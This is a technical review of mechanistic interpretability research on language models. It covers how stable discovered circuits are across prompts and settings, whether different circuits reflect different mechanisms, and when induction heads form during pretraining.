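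When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, the resulting 330 circuits contained different combinations of edges from the same small set. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit. Four of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, including the edge to the output from head 9.9, one of the IOI name movers.

Mahale varied the settings more systematically, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations of settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.04, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The mean overlap was 0.14, about 45 times what chance would produce for circuits of 200 edges, the median size.

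The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a third of them had 10. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 200-edge circuit, their overlap score is only 0.05, so differences in size may explain much of the low overlap. The combination of ablation and corrupted input accounted for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size.

Mahale tested whether such differences would affect an analyst's conclusions by using a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it relies on. The statements for two randomly chosen circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone differed 27% of the time.

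Fixing the random seed that selects the prompts lowered the 73% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all the disagreement in this grid came from the settings. Circuits could still vary substantially across samples once the settings are fixed, because the seed's effect may be small only in comparison with the effect of the settings.

### How the corrupted input changes the question

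Some of the disagreement between settings comes from measuring different quantities rather than from error. On IOI, swapping the repeated name identifies different components from using three unrelated names. Adding random noise to the names' embeddings instead tests which edges respond to a general disturbance of the names. The true value of θ for each edge depends on which of these methods is used, so more prompts would make each of the three circuits more precise without making them more alike.

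Méloux and colleagues tested noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. Stronger noise generally made the circuits less faithful and less alike. Above 0.5, the circuits became more alike again but performed poorly. Perhaps noise that strong disrupts the model in much the same way whatever the prompt, so the method keeps finding the edges that transmit the disruption.

The relative variation peaked at a noise amplitude of about 0.2, where the average error was still fairly low. Méloux and colleagues recommend starting stress tests at this level. Such a test can show that a circuit is fragile, but a circuit found by adding noise is not a second estimate of the one found by swapping names.

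### Conductance-based EAP

Imprecise scores can add to the variation between samples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tries to reduce this with conductance-based EAP (CEAP), a modification of EAP-IG. The two methods differ in how they weight *gₖ*, the gradient of the measure of success with respect to an activation *a* at step *k* of the *K* steps from the corrupted to the clean prompt:

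$$\text{EAP-IG} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\frac{a_K - a_0}{K}, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

EAP-IG in effect assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate, while CEAP uses the actual change in each step. An edge carries a vector, so its score is the sum over the vector's coordinates.

The study's proof includes an example in which two activations, here called P and Q, contribute separately to the output.

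| Step | Change in P | Gradient for P | Change in Q | Gradient for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

P changes most in the second step, when it does not affect the output. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and the true effect of Q is 3 × 1/3 = 1. CEAP gives these values. EAP-IG multiplies P's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3, which gives 1.11. It scores Q correctly at 1, so it wrongly ranks P above Q.

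The study proves that CEAP always ranks contributions correctly when the output is a sum of separate parts. Later components of a transformer combine their inputs nonlinearly, so the proof does not cover whole models.

To test CEAP on IOI, greater-than and agreement, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, and analysed each sentence template separately. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's. The researchers plot the results for each template and circuit size but give no average improvement, and four samples allow only six pairwise comparisons per condition. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. Better scores also cannot remove the variation in the exact effects, or the sharp cut-off that turns small differences into changes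 in circuit membership.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the components that the scoring method selects consistently, without changing the scoring method itself. The procedure works with any discovery method.

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability *p*, independently of the others, and search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
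2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search includes each component.
3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if a statistical test shows that its inclusion rate exceeds a threshold τ. Certify it as outside the circuit if its exclusion rate exceeds τ.
4. Abstain on all other components, which leaves them out of the final circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces *r* prompts. In a fraction *pʳ* of the subsamples, the random deletions remove every affected prompt, so the change makes no difference. The inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − *pʳ*, and a rate that started above τ stays above one half if

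$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, changing one prompt can lower the inclusion rate by at most 40 percentage points, which leaves it above 55%. Changing two prompts could lower it by as much as 64 points, so the guarantee covers only one change. With *p* = 0.99, it covers up to 59 changes.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged within this limit, but the proof guarantees only the majority decision. If an edge's inclusion rate fell from 96% to 56%, most subsamples would still include it, but a full rerun with τ = 0.95 would abstain on it and produce a smaller circuit.

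Most of the tests used image classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16). The only language model tested was GPT-2 small, on three tasks (IOI, a harder version of IOI, and greater-than), with EAP-IG as the search method. On held-out prompts like those used for discovery, the certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges, respectively. Anani and colleagues chose the best values of *p* and τ for each task, which favours their method somewhat.

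The language datasets had only 100 prompts, and the chosen deletion rates were 0.95 or 0.99, so a typical subsample contained about five prompts or one. An edge passes only if it appears in the circuit for almost any such subsample. This works well for tasks with uniform prompts, but an edge that is essential for half the prompts and irrelevant to the rest would probably not pass.

The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts. A different attribution method, type of ablation or size limit could produce a different certified circuit. Stability also does not imply that a component matters, since a method that returned the same edges for every dataset would be perfectly stable.

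### A proposed standard for reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report stability alongside every circuit. They suggest a guideline of a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For gradient methods this should take little extra computation, because researchers can store the scores for each prompt once and average them again for every resample. Anani and colleagues used the same shortcut on ResNet-101, where 1,000 subsamples took 2.4 times as long as a single ordinary search.

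Two circuits of equal size score 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. Of the eight combinations of task and model above, only the single-edge agreement circuit in GPT-2 small passes under the bootstrap. With new prompts, three exceed 0.8. A standard therefore has to specify how researchers resample the prompts, as the guideline does.

A fixed threshold also treats small and large circuits differently. Replacing just one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75, which is enough to fail, but two random selections that each contain 90% of a model's edges would pass by chance. For the index to be informative, researchers would need to report the circuit's size and the value expected by chance.

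Méloux and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the index counts trivial and central edges equally. In the ranked list above, replacing A with E gives an overlap of 0.6, and so does replacing D with E, although A's score is three times D's. A weighted version of the index would compare the scores themselves:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(|s_e|, |s'_e|)}{\sum_e \max(|s_e|, |s'_e|)}$$

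For the two samples in that list, this gives 0.95 instead of 0.33. The weighted index only partly solves the problem, because the scores are estimates and can understate the importance of edges when the model compensates for their removal.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives an example of edges changing with little practical effect. The method finds circuits of sparse autoencoder features and uses them to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits from two samples of examples had an edge overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The resulting steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, where 1 means an identical direction. Both circuits would fail the 0.8 standard, yet they worked almost equally well for building steering vectors. But the vectors average over many features,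 so they would be stable even if the circuit's details were unreliable.

Passing the standard would also be little evidence of stability under other settings, which caused most of the disagreement in Mahale's grid. Different kinds of instability can also produce the same mean. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the overlaps clustered around several values, which suggests that the search returns a few distinct circuits. If half of 100 resamples gave one circuit and half gave another with no edges in common, the mean index would be about 0.5, the same as if every pair of circuits shared two thirds of their edges. Reporting how often each edge appears, and which edges appear together, would distinguish the two cases.

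## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Suppose researchers search for a circuit on two kinds of prompt for the same task and get two different results. It is tempting to conclude that the model does the task in two ways, but this conclusion depends on three claims:

- Membership: the two circuits contain different edges or components.
- Noise: they differ more than circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of prompt do.
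- Transfer: each circuit works best on the kind of prompt it came from.

If the noise claim fails, the difference between the circuits could come from the sample of prompts. If the transfer claim fails, the search may have selected different edges that do the same job. A transfer test checks the transfer claim by running each circuit on the other's prompts. The invented accuracies below are for two circuits, one found on type A prompts and the other on type B prompts.

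| Situation | Circuit A on type A | Circuit A on type B | Circuit B on type A | Circuit B on type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable circuits | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Circuit A is more complete | 95% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Different mechanisms | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |

A circuit can look specialised because it is less complete than another. If circuit A is more complete than circuit B, B does worse on prompts outside its own type. Circuit A handles both types of prompt, so there is no need to assume a second mechanism.

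### Families of addition circuits

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares circuits without choosing a cut-off. Instead of keeping some edges and dropping the rest, a soft circuit *cₛ* gives every edge a score, which is the average effect of ablating it on performance for problems of type *s*. The similarity of two soft circuits, *K*, is the rank correlation between their scores. It is 1 if both put the edges in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average similarity between types of problem exceeds a chosen level ε for every division of the task under consideration:

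$$\inf_{S\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim S}\big[K(c_s,c_{s'})\big]>\varepsilon$$

Here *S* is one way of dividing the task into types, and 𝒫 is the set of divisions.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each of the two numbers had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 types of problem. Linking types with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
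- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 types formed one family, so some edges seem to matter for addition in general.

The families corresponded to differences in accuracy. The order of the numbers does not affect a sum, but the model did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but dropped sharply between some neighbouring types of sum in different families, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven.

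These patterns are too regular to be sampling noise, but they do not show that the model uses a different method for each family. An edge's score is a change in performance, so scores may be smaller and their ranking less reliable where the model performs badly. Lower accuracy could therefore explain some of the difference between soft circuits. The rank correlation also gives equal weight to each of the model's roughly 79,000 edges, most of which probably have little effect on addition.

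A second experiment shows that whether different soft circuits are a bad sign depends on whether the task requires them. Adding parentheses to a Boolean expression that contains only "not" never changes its value, but in the model phi-1.5 it changed the soft circuit significantly and reduced accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contained "and", parentheses can change the value. The soft circuits differed there too, but accuracy was much more stable.

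Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps, increased both accuracy and circuit stability on sports questions. Here the types were random subsets of the same questions, so the measure was closer to variation between samples than between kinds of problem.

Sun acknowledges that two soft circuits may implement the same algorithm, but treats this as a strength of the measure. A model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, and in learning theory, longer descriptions come with weaker guarantees of generalisation. This may be a good reason to prefer a stable model, but if different circuits can implement the same algorithm, we cannot tell from instability alone whether the algorithm changed.

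### Sentence templates with almost disjoint circuits

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a much larger difference in circuit membership. The researchers used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Noise is unlikely to explain this difference, because separate searches on prompts from the same group found similar circuits.

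The researchers conclude that the model uses redundant algorithms for what people would consider a single task. They argue that finding a complete circuit for the task may be impossible because nobody can list every possible template. If so, changing a known circuit could have unpredictable effects on how the model handles unfamiliar wording.

The separation is sometimes less sharp. The researchers also studied small models trained on computer code, using circuits with about 5.2% of the edges. On a task that requires the right closing quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.21 to 0.38, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. On a task about "else" and "elif" statements, it was 0.32 to 0.45. Training models with fewer nonzero weights increased the overlap between templates, but also between the two tasks. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the algorithms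 had merged in the sparser models or were still different but shared parts.

The study includes one small transfer test on two agreement prompts whose circuits had an overlap of 0.13. The scores are the probability of the correct verb forms minus the probability of the incorrect ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
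| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The test shows that the circuit fails to transfer. The researchers emphasise the negative score and interpret it as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction, but a simpler explanation is that the circuit transmits nothing. Everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit that transmitted nothing would therefore produce that prompt's score, which should also be negative. The study doesn't report that score, so the test doesn't necessarily show a reversal.

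In the other direction, the circuit from the "teachers" prompt preserved much of the model's preference on the "senators" prompt. The decisive noun is the second word in one prompt and the last word in the other, so the model has to carry the information over different distances. Some of the difference between the circuits may come from this rather than from separate rules for agreement.

### Different signals into the same attention head

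Circuits can also differ in what their edges carry. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ to find the information that makes a head attend to a particular token. It starts by splitting the match between query and key into separate terms. If *h_d* is the residual stream at the position that attends and *h_s* the stream at the position it attends to, then

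$$(W_Q h_d)\cdot(W_K h_s)=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot h_d)(v_k\cdot h_s)$$

Each term pairs a direction *uₖ* at one position with a direction *vₖ* at the other, and *σₖ* sets the term's strength. The residual stream is a sum, so every earlier component contributes separately along each direction. Franco and colleagues call each contribution a signal. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. It then repeats the process for earlier heads to trace the circuit back towards the input, without using corrupted prompts.

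They applied the method to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The repeated name is either the second of the pair, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", or the first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters that matched the name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

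Name mover head 9.9 appears in the circuits for both orders in GPT-2 small, but the signals that direct its attention from the final "to" point in partly opposite directions between the two orders. In the "Jack and Kelly" example, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". In the "Justin and Daniel" example, the labels are more general and relate to repetition and parallel structure. Franco and colleagues treat the labels as suggestive, since a language model both wrote and judged them.

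This is good evidence that the same component can receive different information, but opposite signals don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 write information about where the repeated name first occurs, and the name movers use it to avoid attending to that position. The position differs between the two name orders, so one mechanism could produce opposite signals.

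Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and distinct parts across languages. In the multilingual model mGPT, IOI circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, although English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same components. Closely related languages had more similar signals, but this comparison includes only six language pairs.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying words

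Makou and colleagues tested all three claims by varying word frequency in a literal copying task, where the rule is the same whatever the words are. They sorted words by their frequency in Pythia's training data and formed four bands of 703 lowercase words, matched for length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, using three independent samples from each of the five conditions per model, which gave 75 circuits. They chose each model's pruning threshold on the control condition alone, so differences between bands cannot come from different thresholds.

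At first, the results look like specialisation. The table shows the overlap between circuits from the same band and from different bands, along with two transfer results. Here, "rare" refers to words in the two lower-frequency bands and "common" to words in the two higher-frequency bands.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
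|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands. The differences are statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between samples from a single band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band have an overlap of only 0.385, and changing the band lowers this by 0.019.

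The transfer results look more impressive, especially the 20-point gap in Pythia-1.4B, but they may arise because one circuit is more complete than the other, as in the invented case. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are somewhat larger than circuits for common words and tend to contain their edges.

### Edges that help on every band

To separate specialisation from size, Makou and colleagues examined the edges that occurred in only one of the five conditions. They started with a universal core, made up of the edges found in all five, and added the edges specific to one band. If those edges carried out a computation for that band, they should help there and do little elsewhere. Transfer efficiency compares the gains in accuracy:

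$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{mean gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

| Model | Gain on own condition | Mean gain on the others | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

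Edges that looked specific to one band therefore helped almost as much on the other bands. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. Without the core, the band-specific edges could not do the task at all. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three samples from their band.

Larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes, so fewer edges appear in every circuit. The universal core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. This drop may not mean that larger models have more specialised circuits, because the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters.

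The universal core also contains the familiar parts of the copying mechanism. Previous-token heads are overrepresented in it, and in Pythia-1.4B it includes all 25 heads whose attention follows the induction pattern. Many band-specific edges involve heads that attend diffusely or to the start of the text.

Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". The circuits look specialised, but there is no reliable sign that they compute different things. Circuits from separate samples of the same band behave similarly. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appear in the circuits from all three samples, yet each circuit works about as well on the other samples as on the one it came from.

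Edges still have a small advantage in their own condition, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Makou and colleagues attribute it to corrupted activations, because it disappears when they set activations to zero instead. This is convincing for Pythia-160M, where circuits still gain accuracy under zero ablation. In the three largest models, zero ablation almost eliminates the gains on every band, so there is little advantage left to detect. With mean ablation, the advantage is not statistically significant, but the estimates for those three models are larger, at 0.05 to 0.07. A weak preference for some frequencies is therefore still possible, but it would be much smaller than the shared effect.

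### How keeping whole components inflates accuracy

Many studies would miss this pattern because they evaluate a circuit by keeping whole components. Suppose component A sends its output to B, C and D, but the circuit includes only the edge from A to B. An edge-level evaluation corrupts what A sends to C and D. A source-level evaluation keeps all three edges clean because A has at least one edge in the circuit, so it tests a larger circuit than the one the search returned.

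For the universal core in Pythia-1.4B, edge-level accuracy is about 12% and source-level accuracy about 97%. The 85-point inflation comes entirely from edges outside the core. It is smaller in the other models and falls to 22 points in Pythia-70M.

Source-level evaluation is still useful for testing which components matter. But when two circuits contain the same components with different edges, it restores the missing edges in both, which makes the circuits identical. It therefore cannot be used to test whether the differences between their edges matter.

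### Swapping activations between frequency bands

Makou and colleagues also tested, without using the circuits, whether a model's internal states were interchangeable. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, but replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a second prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The success rates of swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

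This shows that the model represents the answer in a compatible form across bands. It is weaker evidence about how the model computed the answer, because the swaps worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then, two different mechanisms could have produced answers in the same form.

The one clear effect of frequency was that the models' predictions settled later for rare words. Predictions decoded from the residual stream after each layer settled after 78–90% of the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common words. The extracted circuits showed almost the same delay as the full models. Frequency can therefore affect when the answer emerges without changing which edges produce it.

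### A task with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can detect specialisation when it exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. These six models therefore used different components for the two rules. The table shows their circuit analysis results.

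| Comparison | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on the other set of prompts | Almost unchanged | 58% |

The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with a transfer efficiency of about −6%. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as attention and MLP blocks. It might miss subtler differences. For example, ACDC pools token positions here, so the method might not detect that one edge serves different purposes at different positions.

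A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 94–99% across three frequency bands of nouns matched for length. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically reliable advantage (1.9 percentage points) for a circuit's own band. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer worked better from common to rare nouns than from rare to common. The opposite result for copying therefore does not seem to reflect a general difference in how models process rare words.

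### Several valid circuits in one network

Different circuits can pass the same tests because those tests may have more than one solution. This is called non-identifiability. A network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, provides a simple example. The invented network below has four hidden neurons:

- A is 1 if *x* or *y* is 1.
- B is 1 if both are 1.
- C is 1 if only *x* is 1.
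- D is 1 if only *y* is 1.

The output is 1 if A − B + C + D is greater than 0.5.

| *x* | *y* | A − B | C + D | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we set C and D to zero, A and B still give the right output for every input, and the same is true the other way round. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they share no hidden neurons and use different algorithms. One checks for "at least one, but not both", and the other checks the two successful cases separately.

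A necessity test would show that neither circuit is indispensable here. But suppose all four neurons can affect the output only through a fifth neuron, R. The circuits {A, B, R} and {C, D, R} are both faithful, and removing either one disables the network because it removes R. Each circuit passes both tests, although their Jaccard index is only 0.2. Makou and colleagues' circuits fit this pattern. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, although many of their edges were replaceable.

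Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this problem is in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. For example, if a neuron's activation is *x* + *y*, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if only 0 counts as "off", and an AND gate if both 0 and 1 do. Later neurons ruled out some combinations of labels, but an average of 536 remained for each circuit, giving more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

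They also tried starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched it under intervention. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each. This kind of causal test also failed to identify a single explanation.

These totals exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because adding a harmless edge to a valid circuit creates another valid circuit, and the count includes both. Choosing the smallest circuit may not leave only one, since {A, B} and {C, D} in the invented network are the same size.

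As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a model that has to do many tasks may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone.

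Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a model. Either XOR circuit predicts the output perfectly. But a search may return {A, B} for some prompts and {C, D} for others, even though the network does the same thing each time.

Non-identifiability can arise because the model has parallel routes, as in the XOR example, or because the criteria don't determine whether unimportant edges belong in the circuit. Makou and colleagues could not tell which explanation applies to Pythia. They suggest ablating several of the alternative circuits, which would help show whether the model has independent routes.

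### Would the template differences survive transfer tests?

The table shows how far each study supports the three claims.

| Evidence | Membership | Noise | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Sun | Different edge rankings | Families follow the numbers' lengths | Not tested |
| Agreement templates, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Almost disjoint between two groups | Much higher overlap within groups | One pair of prompts, with mixed results |
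| IOI name orders, Franco and colleagues | Different signals, many shared components | Clear clusters | Not tested |
| Word frequency, Makou and colleagues | Different edges | Small but reliable difference | Nearly equal performance across bands |
| Two-rule task, Makou and colleagues | Mostly different edges | Large difference | Fails between rules |

The word-frequency result is compatible with the template results. Frequency changed the overlap between circuits by only a few hundredths, while the circuits for the two groups of agreement templates had almost no overlap. Templates can also change which words matter and how far apart they are. Makou and colleagues' agreement experiment kept the sentence structure fixed, so it did not test the effect of such changes.

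Their closest test of a structural change removed the ten distractor words from the copying prompts in Pythia-160M. The resulting circuit had an overlap of 0.54 with the standard one, and each circuit lost only two to four percentage points on the other's prompts. Sequence length alone therefore did not require a new mechanism. But both versions followed the same copying rule, whereas agreement with a nearby noun and agreement across a long phrase may follow different rules.

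Some of the differences between the agreement circuits would probably remain. The circuit from the "senators" prompt failed on the "teachers" prompt, and the circuits for the template groups overlapped even less than those for the two rules in Makou and colleagues' control. But one pair of prompts is too little evidence that every template has its own mechanism, especially since the "teachers" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt. Researchers could test this better by finding several circuits per template from separate samples, matching their sizes and running each circuit on every template. They could then add the template-specific edges to a shared core, as Makou and colleagues did for frequency.

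For IOI, a transfer test on whole edges would probably succeed, because the circuits for both name orders share many heads. The difference that Franco and colleagues describe could still exist, since the same edges could carry different signals. To test for it, researchers would need to transfer the signals between name orders and see how head 9.9 responds. Wang and colleagues did a similar experiment when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Their result is consistent with the name movers using a common position signal, which favours one mechanism with different inputs over two separate mechanisms.

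## Formation and turnover of induction heads in pretraining

Training can also change a circuit. Induction heads are a good case to study because they form early and a simple attention test finds them at any checkpoint.

Olsson and colleagues introduced the claim that induction heads form in an abrupt "phase change". They studied 34 transformers over the course of training, including small models with and without MLP blocks and a series ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they measured how strongly every head attended to the token that induction would copy. They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much better the model predicts text late in a passage than near its start:

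$$\text{in-context learning} = \text{loss}(50\text{th token}) - \text{loss}(500\text{th token})$$

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads and a small bump in the loss curve appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

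Individual predictions changed as induction would suggest. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

### Causal evidence for the phase change

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. First, they changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key of the current token with that of the token before it:

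$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes two experiments that test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. The first changed the architecture so that each head's keys blend the current token's key with the previous token's, in a proportion set by a learned parameter α. This blend replaces the previous-token head that induction normally needs in an earlier layer, so a single layer is enough. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The second experiment ablated heads one at a time in small models. In those without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

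The table gives their own rating of the evidence.

| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP blocks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints of each. In these models, heads in different layers could start working together at the phase change, which might produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. They also consider their case weaker for the end of training than for the phase change, because the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stays constant. Ablating a head in the final model cannot settle whether this happened because, as Barez and colleagues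 point out, it shows only that the head is necessary at that checkpoint.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) intervened on the training data instead. They estimated which sequences most influenced the induction heads of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models with up to a tenth of the data removed or repeated. Removing influential sequences delayed the heads and repeating them sped the heads up, while doing the same to random sequences had little effect. In-context learning changed in the same direction. This strengthens the case that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but the influential sequences were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML, and could have improved in-context learning in other ways too. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all conditions, so the selected data mainly affected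 when they formed.

The timing also depends on how developers set up training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before induction heads emerge follows

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, well before the window that Olsson and colleagues observed in their own models.

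### Tracking three models with an attention screen

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, asked whether the heads that form early in training are still the ones in use at the end. Xu examined one training run each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 64 small MLP blocks in every layer, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the published schedule lists nine each for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

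The test uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each, a pair AB occurs once and A then occurs again, so the correct next token is B. A head's selectivity is its attention to B divided by its attention to a typical other position. The induction circuit at a checkpoint consists of the heads with a selectivity of at least 50, a threshold that corresponds to roughly a sixth of a head's attention going to B. Xu used similar tests to find heads that attend to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token.

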